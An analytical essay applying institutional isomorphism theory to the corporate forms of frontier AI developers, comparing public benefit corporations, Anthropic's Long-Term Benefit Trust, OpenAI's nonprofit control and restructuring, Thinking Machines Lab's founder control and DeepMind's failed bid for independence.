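# Why Frontier AI Developers Adopt Similar Corporate Forms, and Whether the Forms Change What They Do

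## What are these corporate forms, and why might companies grow alike?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several have an unusual legal form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. As of December 2026, each also gives a separate body that exists to serve a mission the power to elect directors. This body is a trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI.

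Two companies that compete for the same customers and researchers have thus arrived at similar corporate forms. Sociologists use the term institutional isomorphism for the process by which organisations facing the same social environment come to resemble one another. This process could explain the resemblance, but the idea also raises the suspicion that the companies chose these forms to look proper, because the sociologists who developed it were studying structures adopted for that reason. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on what the forms do as well as on why the companies chose them.

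### The legal forms

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the stockholders who put money into it. Each share they receive normally carries a vote in the election of directors and a claim on the profits. The directors, acting together as a board, hire and fire the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, such as selling the company. They owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the directors of an ordinary corporation serve the company and its stockholders.

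The duty leaves directors considerable discretion, because courts rarely second-guess a business decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. The board of an ordinary corporation can therefore pay for safety research, or turn away a lucrative customer, and defend the choice as good for the company in the long run. But it cannot announce that it will sacrifice the stockholders' interests to someone else's.

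The public benefit corporation (PBC) changes that duty. Its charter, the founding document filed with the state, names one or more public benefits. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the named benefit, but the Delaware statute does not specify how much weight each should get. In other respects a PBC is a normal business. It can pay dividends and list on a stock exchange, and its stockholders elect its directors unless the charter provides otherwise. A PBC does not need to be certified as a "B Corp", a label that the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that pass its assessment.

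The PBC form changes what directors must consider but not who elects them. Stockholders who grew impatient with the mission could vote out a board that took it seriously and elect one more willing to favor their interests. The new directors would have the same duty to balance interests, but they could weigh those interests differently. A company that worries about this needs another mechanism that takes some or all of the power to elect directors away from investors.

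A nonprofit parent is one such device. A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no owners and cannot pay its surplus to insiders. Its directors owe their duty to its mission, and the state attorney general can take them to court if they betray it. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business.

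Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, as when a parent leaves money for a child, but in a purpose trust they hold it to achieve a purpose. Courts in England and America long distrusted purpose trusts outside charity, because a trust without beneficiaries has nobody with an obvious reason to sue when the trustees neglect their task. Delaware now allows such trusts by statute. The LTBT's main property is a special share in Anthropic that gives the trustees the right to elect directors.

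That share is possible because a charter can separate the rights that a share usually combines. Technology founders have long used such charters to keep control after selling most of their economic stake. The founders of Google and Facebook, for example, hold shares with ten votes each. A charter can go further and create a share with the right to elect directors and hardly any claim on profits. Its holder has no financial reason to betray the mission or to pay close attention to it. Because the right exists only in the charter, the rules for amending the charter matter as much as the share itself.

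### Structures that organisations adopt to look proper

The usual explanation for an organisation's structure is that the structure works. This was the standard view in the study of organisations in the 1970s. It had roots in the work of the German sociologist Max Weber and held that, as work and trade grew more complex, organisations with clear offices, rules and hierarchies displaced others because they coordinated that activity better. But Meyer and Rowan (1977) pointed out in *Institutionalized Organizations* that researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to control anything. If the formal structure does not govern the work, good coordination cannot be the whole reason for having it.

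They argued instead that organisations take much of their structure from "myths" in the society around them. A myth here is a rule about how a proper organisation looks, which people accept without checking it against results, though it need not be false. An organisation that follows the rule gains legitimacy, meaning that people generally believe it is proper and acceptable. Investors then lend to it more readily, employees commit themselves to it, and officials leave it alone. An organisation that lacks the expected parts, or invents its own, can be accused of negligence.

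In Meyer and Rowan's examples, employers needed safety rules, departments and programmes once workplace safety had become a public issue with its own laws and specialists. A building needs No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", for its owner to avoid a charge of negligence. Companies hire economists whose forecasts perhaps nobody reads or believes, but the forecasts reassure investors and, after a failure, help managers show that they had been prudent.

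How strongly this logic applies depends on how well outsiders can judge what an organisation produces. A driver can inspect a car, and the government can test it. A school's output is much harder to appraise, so people judge the school by whether it has qualified teachers and a recognised curriculum. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations along a line between those extremes. A frontier AI developer seems to belong near both ends, because customers can quickly compare its models with a rival's but have no comparable way to check whether the company is making the arrival of powerful AI go well for humanity. The mission clauses and the trusts concern that unobservable output, where one would expect appearance to matter most.

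### Three pressures toward sameness

Meyer and Rowan explained why a single organisation borrows its structure. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, two young academics at Yale, asked why whole populations of organisations end up looking the same. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, traces Powell's interest partly to a scene outside an office window in 1979, when business students in jeans and bright colours ran to the bathrooms and came out in white shirts and navy jackets for interviews with consulting firms. DiMaggio and Powell published their answer in the *American Sociological Review* in 1983 as "The Iron Cage Revisited", a phrase adapted from Weber, and it became the most cited paper in that journal's history. The *American Journal of Sociology* had earlier rejected it outright, according to Powell (2023), in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*.

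They studied the organisational field, meaning all the organisations that together make up a recognised area of life, including suppliers, customers, regulators and rivals that sell similar things. An AI developer's field includes other developers, chip makers, cloud companies, large investors and the government agencies that deal with them. The breadth matters because two competitors may resemble each other due to a third party that competes with neither.

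DiMaggio and Powell distinguished two ways organizations become similar. Competitive isomorphism comes from the market. For example, airlines fly similar aircraft because an airline whose planes burn more fuel loses money, and either changes its fleet or fails. Institutional isomorphism comes from the need for legitimacy, and it can spread a structure that makes no organization more efficient. It works through three mechanisms.

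Coercive pressure comes from governments, courts, investors and others on whom an organisation depends. A law is the plainest example, but a large buyer that deals only with certified suppliers also applies this pressure. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of research, cites Lauren Edelman's 1992 study of American employers under equal employment law. The employers changed their formal structures before their practices, and they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.

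Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others that seem successful or legitimate when they are uncertain what to do. Copying saves the effort of working out an answer and is easy to defend if things go wrong. One study in the same review followed an elite bank as it compared its practices with those of other firms. The bank tended to imitate prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives.

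Normative pressure spreads through shared training, professions and networks. People with the same training carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next. Meyer and Rowan had already described one example, in which psychologists developed a theory of how to select staff and certified specialists in it, and personnel departments then appeared in all kinds of organisations.

Real cases usually involve several of these mechanisms at once. DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, the public television station in New York, after the Reagan administration had slashed the government funding the station relied on. WNET had reason not to upset its critics in Washington, which is coercive pressure. In Harrison's account, it was also susceptible to copying competitors in uncertain times and to the similarity that develops as staff move between employers. The consultants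 recommended replacing its many autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and WNET came to look like any other broadcaster. No one could have told from the new organisation chart alone which pressure had produced it. It is similarly difficult to determine why AI developers chose their charters.

DiMaggio and Powell also never settled in what respect organisations were supposed to become alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson find that only a minority of later studies measured similarity, while most tracked the spread of a practice and assumed that similarity followed. This matters for AI developers because companies can share the label "public benefit corporation" but differ in who can dismiss the chief executive.

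### When the theory predicts convergence

The 1983 paper contains a dozen hypotheses about when organisations grow alike fastest, most of which involve dependence on others, uncertainty about what works, ambiguous goals or a professional staff.

DiMaggio and Powell expected an organisation to grow more like those it depends on, and a field to grow more uniform when its vital resources come from one source or a few similar ones. AI developers plainly have this kind of dependence. Training frontier models takes billions of dollars and enormous numbers of specialised chips, which come from a small circle of investors, cloud companies and chip makers. But nearly all of these suppliers are ordinary corporations or investment funds, so developers that grew to resemble them would drift toward the ordinary corporation and away from mission trusts. Dependence can explain the unusual forms only if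 somebody with power over the developers wanted those forms, or at least accepted them.

Founders also face uncertainty, at least about governance. Nobody has shown which arrangement of boards and trustees makes a company handle a dangerous technology more carefully, so a founder who wants such an arrangement has little guidance except what respected peers have done. DiMaggio and Powell also predicted that organisations converge faster when they can see few alternative models, and a company seeking a structure that protects its mission and lets it raise billions has very few to consider.

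The condition about ambiguous goals holds for only part of what the companies do. Revenue and a model's score on a coding test are clear goals, but "benefiting humanity" is very ambiguous. The legal forms exist to protect that ambiguous goal, so the condition holds for the goal that matters in explaining why companies adopt them.

Professional staff is the hardest condition to judge. DiMaggio and Powell had in mind organisations that hire on academic credentials and whose managers are active in professional associations. AI researchers often hold doctorates from the same few departments, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers. The lawyers who draft the companies' charters are licensed professionals, but machine learning, unlike medicine and law, has no licence and no professional body that can expel a member.

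In his 2023 lecture, Powell limited the theory's scope. Where competition is fierce and rewards performance, competition alone makes organisations alike, and the three institutional mechanisms explain the other cases. The theory may still apply to the legal forms of frontier developers, even though they compete fiercely, because buyers choose a model for its ability and price and hardly any ask who elects the seller's directors. If the market selects for a legal form at all, it probably does so through investors and recruits. If gifted researchers prefer to work for a company with a binding mission, for example, the PBC and the trust would be competitive advantages, but those advantages would consist largely of legitimacy. This would blur the theory's distinction between competitive and institutional isomorphism.

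DiMaggio and Powell revisited the theory in their 2023 essay "The Iron Cage Redux". By Harrison's account, it stresses the role of consulting firms in spreading a few organisational models across a whole country. Powell's lecture is more critical of the original paper. Under the heading "Friendly Fire", he listed objections that a reviewer would raise today: coercive isomorphism closely resembles the older idea of resource dependence, in which organisations yield to whoever controls what they need; the paper doesn't explain how established structures die out; and it doesn't address what happens when the mechanisms conflict, for instance when two groups of professionals clash. Powell also proposed two further mechanisms: proselytising, in which an organisation champions its own model to others, and convening, in which it sets the agenda by bringing others together.

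These objections matter for AI companies. A developer can drop a corporate form as well as adopt one, and a theory of adoption does little to explain why it would drop one. Investors and safety-minded employees may want different things. A company that publicises its governance as an example for the industry is trying to persuade others to adopt it, so if others follow, describing them as passive imitators would leave out that company's efforts.

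### Two kinds of decoupling, and the question of sincerity

A structure that an organisation adopts for the sake of outsiders may fit its daily work badly. Meyer and Rowan considered several responses: the organisation can refuse the structure, isolate itself, admit openly that the structure does not suit the work, or promise reform, but each of these loses it support or legitimacy. The more stable solution, which they called decoupling, is to keep the structure visible while doing the work differently. Managers and outsiders then stop inspecting closely, because inspection would expose the gap. The organisation also redefines its goals as activities: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients."

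Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a gap between means and ends has become a more common and more damaging form of decoupling, and that it is hidden by the usual focus on gaps between policy and practice. An organisation with a means–ends gap does what its policy requires, but the activity does little for the goal. This tends to happen where it is hard to see how the activity and the goal connect. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become more complex internally, to reform themselves endlessly, and to divert resources from their core goals into monitoring and evaluation.

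For an AI developer, the two gaps would look quite different. If a charter lets trustees elect directors, but the trustees never use the power or rubber-stamp the chief executive's candidates, there is a gap between policy and practice, and an outsider with access to the records could find it. The other gap is between means and ends. Trustees might choose independent directors with great care, and those directors might read every safety report and vote on every release, yet the company's models might be no safer than they would have been under an ordinary board. Because everyone had done what the documents require, a court would find no breach and a journalist would find no scandal, but the form would have failed at its purpose. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling (2024)* applies the same test to corporate social responsibility, where evidence that a company carries out its programmes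 does not show what they do for the environment and society.

In this theory, a company that adopts a form for legitimacy may still be sincere. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the good faith such structures generate is "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves to an organisation's public face often work hard behind the scenes to make it come true. They declined to take a position on whether loosely coupled organisations serve society well overall. Boxenbaum and Jonsson read Meyer and Rowan more severely, describing decoupling as a conscious disconnect and adding that an organisation that practises it must avoid close inspection or be exposed as a fraud. On their reading, one useful sign of decoupling is whether a company welcomes or avoids outside scrutiny of how its structure works.

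Why a company adopted a form is a separate question from whether the form works. The employers in Edelman's study changed their structures under legal pressure, and their practices followed. A founder may copy a rival's trust out of conviction, having found no better idea, or copy it cynically and discover years later that the trustees intend to use their votes. A right in a charter is enforceable whether the company invented the arrangement or borrowed it.

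## How similar are the developers' corporate forms?

Frontier developers describe their purposes in almost the same words. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes mission statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that all refer to serving humanity. Their corporate forms are less alike. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, each with a body responsible for its mission, while Google DeepMind is a unit of an ordinary for-profit corporation and has no such body.

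How similar the developers are depends on whether one compares their legal labels, control of their boards, or their conduct. The legal label in a company's charter is the easiest to compare. Control of the board is harder to establish, partly because the rules may be in shareholder agreements that outsiders have never seen. Conduct is the hardest to compare and matters most. Two companies can match on one of these and differ on the others, so each needs to be compared separately.

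### Fifteen developers compared

The table is current to early December 2026 unless a cell gives another date. The legal forms of eight developers come from the late 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The entries for xAI, Inflection and Meta also draw on *AI Governance*, a June 2026 essay by the investment firm Variant. The first row is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last preliminary prospectus before the company sold shares to the public, and on the description of the final prospectus in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). For private companies that have not published their shareholder agreements, the fourth column gives only the default rule that the owners elect the board.

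| Developer | Legal form | Year adopted | Who elects the board | Mission body | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | 2021 | Trust elects four directors; a general vote, with 50.1% in the founders' hands, elects three | Long-Term Benefit Trust, since 2023 | Public company since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit | 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Confidential filing for a listing, June 2026 |
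| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | 2025 | Stockholders; founders reportedly have 100 votes a share | None announced | Released an open-weights model, July 2026 |
| Inflection AI | PBC | By 2024 | Founders and investors | None | Lost its chief executive and most staff to Microsoft, 2024 |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | Benefit corporation 2023–2024 | Stockholders | None | Not a PBC, June 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | For-profit start-up; no benefit status announced | 2024 | Stockholders | None announced | No change of form announced |
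| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google | Sold to Google 2014 | Google, the sole owner | None | Head reports to Google's chief executive, August 2026 |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | At founding | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | None | No change |
| Microsoft | Ordinary listed corporation | At founding | Stockholders | None | No change |
| Amazon | Ordinary listed corporation | At founding | Stockholders | None | No change |
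| Mistral AI | French for-profit company | 2023 | Shareholders | None announced | No change of form announced |
| DeepSeek | Chinese for-profit company | 2023 | Shareholders | None announced | For-profit, late 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Chinese for-profit company | 2023 | Shareholders | None announced | No change of form announced |
| Z.ai | Chinese for-profit company | 2019 | Shareholders | None announced | For-profit, late 2025 |
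| Alibaba Cloud | Unit of Alibaba | At founding | Alibaba | None | For-profit, late 2025 |

OpenAI is the oldest of the American start-ups, so it is a little surprising that it was the last of the group to adopt the PBC form. Delaware created the PBC in 2013, two years before Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Anthropic's founders chose the PBC in 2021 and added the trust in 2023. xAI took Nevada's version of the form in April 2023, and Thinking Machines Lab began as a PBC in February 2025. OpenAI converted its for-profit arm in October 2025.

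Five of the fifteen have therefore held the label, and four still held it at last report. All five are American start-ups whose founders announced a purpose beyond profit. The Chinese companies and Mistral could hardly have adopted the PBC form, because it is a creation of American state law. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon could have converted with their stockholders' consent. Variant names the software company Veeva as the first public company to convert, and cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann that found nineteen PBCs trading on American markets.

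### The same label with different people in control

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic writes that it added the trust because it considers public benefit corporation (PBC) status insufficient on its own. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that the PBC form was "a flexibility, not a mandate". The PBCs differ in who elects their directors.

Anthropic's history shows how much control of a company can change while its label stays the same. According to Time, the trust elected one of five directors in mid-2024 and voting stockholders elected the rest. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the trust could fill four of seven seats, one of them vacant, while holders of common stock elected two directors and investors with voting preferred stock elected one. Anthropic then went public, announcing on 20 November that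 the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). The new charter replaced the investors' seat with a general vote for three directors, and a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of that vote. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock by Zinner's reading of the prospectus, hold shares with no vote on general matters.

The founders can thus outvote every other stockholder on three board seats, and the trust fills the other four, so no outside investor can put anyone on the board over their opposition.

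Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation, when the conversion took effect, held equity worth about $130 billion in the business it controls. Inflection had no body responsible for protecting its mission. According to Variant, its founders and investors held both the voting power and the financial stake, and when Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff in 2024, nobody with a duty to the mission was in a position to object. Inflection remained a PBC with the same stated purpose but few staff.

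The two companies controlled by a mission body are therefore exceptions even among PBCs. Protection from outside investors is much more common, and companies with no mission clause have it too. Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's equity but has a majority of its votes. In 2024 most of the other stockholders who voted supported a proposal to give the board's lead independent director power over its agenda, but Zuckerberg's votes alone defeated it. Founders who distrust investors can hand control to trustees or keep it themselves, and one of the PBCs went further than Meta in keeping control with its founder.

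### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer. eWeek reported that the company was a public benefit corporation with about thirty staff, many of them from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. A few months later, as the terms of its first large funding round emerged, the technology news site The Information reported that Murati would have a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one (cited in Garfinkle, 2025, *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*).

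Murati can outvote all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she has five votes and the other four directors have one each, and her margin is one vote whatever the size of the board. The founding team would also hold shares with a hundred times the usual voting weight. Founders who owned just over 1 percent of the stock could then outvote all the other shareholders, so investors would have little chance of replacing the board.

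These terms were reported while the deal was still under negotiation, and the company declined to comment on them. By July 2025 it had closed the round, raising $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to the Wikipedia article *Thinking Machines Lab*. If the final deal included the reported terms, the company's directors have the PBC duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but one of them decides how to balance the two.

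Investors disagreed about the arrangement. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures called it "a governance innovation" that solves the familiar problem of investors gaining board seats with each round until they outnumber everyone else. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of a board, which is to check major decisions such as a sale of the company, and expected few investors to accept it. Garfinkle added that such terms may not last, since a company that performs poorly will face more conventional demands in its next round. Thinking Machines has not yet appeared to perform poorly. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the valuation under discussion at $40 billion or more, and *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (Wheatley, 2026) covered its release of a model that anyone can download.

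Murati saw OpenAI's board remove its chief executive, and a deciding vote would prevent her own board from doing the same to her, though it is not publicly known whether that was her motive. In June 2026 she made her first public appearance in eighteen months, and *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports her argument that AI has too few structural checks. That argument is hard to reconcile with a structure that lets the founder win every board vote, unless she has in mind checks from outside the company. The company's label differs from Meta's, but its control structure resembles Meta's far more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

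### Conduct

Lévesque compares the developers' conduct directly and concludes that their corporate forms have made little difference. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took separate routes, but in her judgement all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission. She attributes this to the cost of the technology, which forces every developer to keep raising capital.

The sums support her point about the need for capital. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and the private sale alongside it, but Zinner puts its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at roughly $900 billion. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided on timing. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard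 Law Review* (2025), uses the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's phrase "amoral drift" for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal limits, and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted a long way.

But similar conduct is weak evidence that the forms do nothing. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary corporation, and three companies are too few to average out their other differences. The mission and profit also often favor the same decision. Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way to slow frontier development, and Variant observes that a coordinated slowdown would also have kept its competitors behind it. Only decisions in which following the mission meant giving up money can show whether a charter binds a company.

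If Lévesque is right, convergence in conduct would also need a different explanation from convergence in form. In her account, Google behaves like the others without sharing their label or their mission bodies. That suggests the convergence in conduct comes from competition for capital and customers, the kind of isomorphism that DiMaggio and Powell attributed to markets, rather than from the pursuit of legitimacy.

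### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google DeepMind has an ordinary corporate form, but not for lack of interest in the alternatives. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and within four years Google, Zuckerberg and Musk all wanted to buy it. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis went to dinner with Zuckerberg largely to hurry Google along, and that Hassabis told Musk he lacked the computing power. Google bought the company in early 2014 for £400 million.

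Google promised DeepMind's founders an independent ethics board. According to Variant, the board met once before Google replaced it, and DeepMind declined to name its members. For years afterwards, DeepMind's managers negotiated for more autonomy. The *Wall Street Journal* made the talks public in May 2021. According to the opening of its report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, the managers had wanted an independent legal structure for their sensitive research, and Google had called off the talks the month before. According to The Verge Today, the founders had suggested, among other things, a nonprofit's legal structure, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google kept oversight of the research through a board made up mostly of its own senior executives.

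The bid failed mainly because Google held all of DeepMind's shares, so DeepMind could get a new structure only if Google agreed. The founders' bargaining position had been strongest in 2014, when several buyers were competing, but they obtained a promise then rather than a right in a charter. By 2021 Google was also covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted commercial results from it. Mallaby puts Google's spending on the London research at nearly a billion dollars a year. An independent DeepMind would have had to find that money elsewhere or persuade Google to keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled.

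Anthropic's founders set up their PBC in the same year that Google ended the talks. They owned the company and wrote its charter before any large investor had arrived. That freedom also meant that, unlike DeepMind, they had no parent company to fund them. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes Google as "a parent company that prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. DeepMind fits DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis about dependence well, since it drew its money and computers from one ordinary corporation and ended up with the same corporate form.

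DeepMind's remaining autonomy then shrank. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, presented the move as an effort to keep pace with rivals. The British company still exists on paper, and in its 2024 accounts the directors report on their duty under the ordinary company statute to promote the company's long-term success. Hassabis stepped back as chief executive in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, reported that the new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, answers directly to Google's chief executive and does not hold a separate DeepMind title.

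In 2026, Google agreed to let the American military use its models for almost any purpose. According to the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. Under the legal form that DeepMind lacked, Google would have had to persuade voting trustees to accept the contract, though they might have agreed.

### The denominator problem

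Most accounts of unusual AI companies leave out DeepMind because it ended up without an unusual corporate form. In a Harvard law journal, Fan and Nguyen examine the innovative structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their selection is reasonable for learning how such structures work, but it cannot show how common they are, because it includes only companies that adopted one.

The adoption rate depends heavily on which companies are counted. Of the fifteen developers in the table, five have ever held the label. Counting all fifteen may be too strict, because Microsoft chose its form decades before anyone needed a charter for frontier AI, and converting an old company is harder than founding a new one in the desired form. Of the ten that began as independent start-ups in 2015 or later, five took the label. Of the six American companies in that group (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Inflection, Thinking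 Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence), five did.

Five out of six is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because one reason to think of these companies as founded on a public mission is that they wrote a mission into their charters. Safe Superintelligence and DeepMind are useful checks. Safe Superintelligence has its mission in its name but has not announced benefit status, and adding DeepMind makes the figure five out of seven. Mallaby found that every early AI laboratory began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. If so, the concern was more common than the legal form.

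Counts based on public labels also miss companies that drop a mission structure. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, more than a year after the company had quietly ended that status. The institute corrected the entry in its next edition. Companies announce a mission structure when they adopt one but have good reason not to publicize dropping it, so counts based on press coverage will tend to be too high.

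Control is the feature that the fewest developers share. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission body that chooses a majority of the directors, and they arranged it differently. Because both are among the strongest developers, the pattern matters more than two cases out of fifteen would suggest, but it is no more certain. The five companies that adopted the label are also not independent cases. All seven of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI, Musk helped start OpenAI before founding xAI, and Murati was a senior executive at OpenAI. Five related cases cannot support a statistical test of why companies choose the form, so the evidence has to come from dates, documents and the reasons the people involved gave at the time.

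## Do governments, courts and investors push developers into these forms?

Coercive pressure should leave better evidence than imitation or shared professional habits, because people who can compel a company usually do so through contracts, court filings and signed agreements. OpenAI's restructuring produced many of each. Between 2019 and 2025, the company moved from a structure it had invented to one that resembles Anthropic's, while investors made billions of dollars conditional on change and two state attorneys general examined its plans. If outside pressure explains any frontier developer's corporate form, it should explain OpenAI's.

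### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donations and raised $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2019 its leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to supply that much. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI created a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit and sold stakes in the partnership.

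OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could receive at most a hundred times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements stating prominently that the mission came before their returns.

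Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founders who announced the partnership, wrote that they knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. Delaware had by then offered the PBC for more than five years. Brockman and Sutskever did not explain why it was unsuitable, but the PBC form does not by itself cap investors' returns or give a nonprofit control.

The need for capital changed OpenAI's form in 2019 but did not make it resemble any other company's. Investors still accepted unusual terms then, and the partnership raised a little over $100 million, followed by $1 billion from Microsoft.

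### What investors asked for

Five years later, in October 2024, the sums were much larger. OpenAI was on course for $3.6 billion in revenue that year and losses of more than $5 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024). Investors in that funding round received convertible notes, loans that turn into shares when agreed conditions are met. By Reuters' account, OpenAI had to become a for-profit that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled and remove the cap on returns. If it did not do so within two years, the investors could take their money back or renegotiate the company's $157 billion valuation.

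In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, $20 billion of which depended on OpenAI changing how it divided its profits. SoftBank would pass on up to $10 billion of the total to co-investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December if it completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, with some leeway into early 2026. Otherwise it would get only $10 billion more. A waterfall is the order in which a company's profits flow to each group with a claim on them, so OpenAI had to replace its system of profit caps and the nonprofit's right to whatever lay above them.

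In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined because the structure did not offer ordinary, easily understood equity. OpenAI was defending its restructuring and had a strong incentive to present it as necessary, but the published terms support the claim that its funding was conditional.

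Powell's remark that coercive isomorphism closely resembles the older idea of resource dependence fits OpenAI's dealings with its investors well. The investors had no authority over OpenAI, but it needed their money, and in return they asked for ordinary shares and no limit on profits. An ordinary corporation would have given them both. SoftBank's published condition mentions neither a public benefit corporation nor the nonprofit's control.

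### The December plan and the attorneys general

OpenAI announced its response on 27 December 2024. It wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its for-profit arm would become a Delaware PBC that ran the business, with ordinary stock and the OpenAI mission as its public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its existing rights for shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company and become a very rich foundation with a minority stake in it.

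This plan is the nearest thing to a record of what investors' pressure would have produced without opposition. State attorneys general could oppose it because OpenAI began as a charity, and they supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the attorney general is mainly responsible for supervising charitable trusts, including those of nonprofits from other states that hold assets there. The two attorneys general are a clearer example of coercive pressure than the investors because their power was purely legal.

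Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review of OpenAI's conversion in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also examined it. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and former employees asked both officials to stop the conversion.

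On 5 May 2025 OpenAI conceded that its nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a PBC. In the announcement by OpenAI (2025), board chair Bret Taylor attributed the decision to civic leaders and to "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice called its part "engagement and prompting". In both accounts, the officials' intervention came before the decision. OpenAI had no evident commercial reason to make the change, since Reuters reported that some of its investors had bargained for the opposite.

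Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the petitioners were wrong to think the company meant to end the nonprofit's control. That was true by then, but the December plan was still in force when the petitioners wrote.

The investors accepted the reversal quite calmly. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that "nothing has really changed" (NBC DFW), but repeated that the restructuring had to be finished by the end of the year. Microsoft held out longer. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) put Microsoft's investments and commitments at $13 billion or more and described its consent as the most important still missing. The terms it accepted, as Fortune (2025) reported them, were commercial. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 at the latest, and got OpenAI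 to commit to buying another $250 billion of its cloud services.

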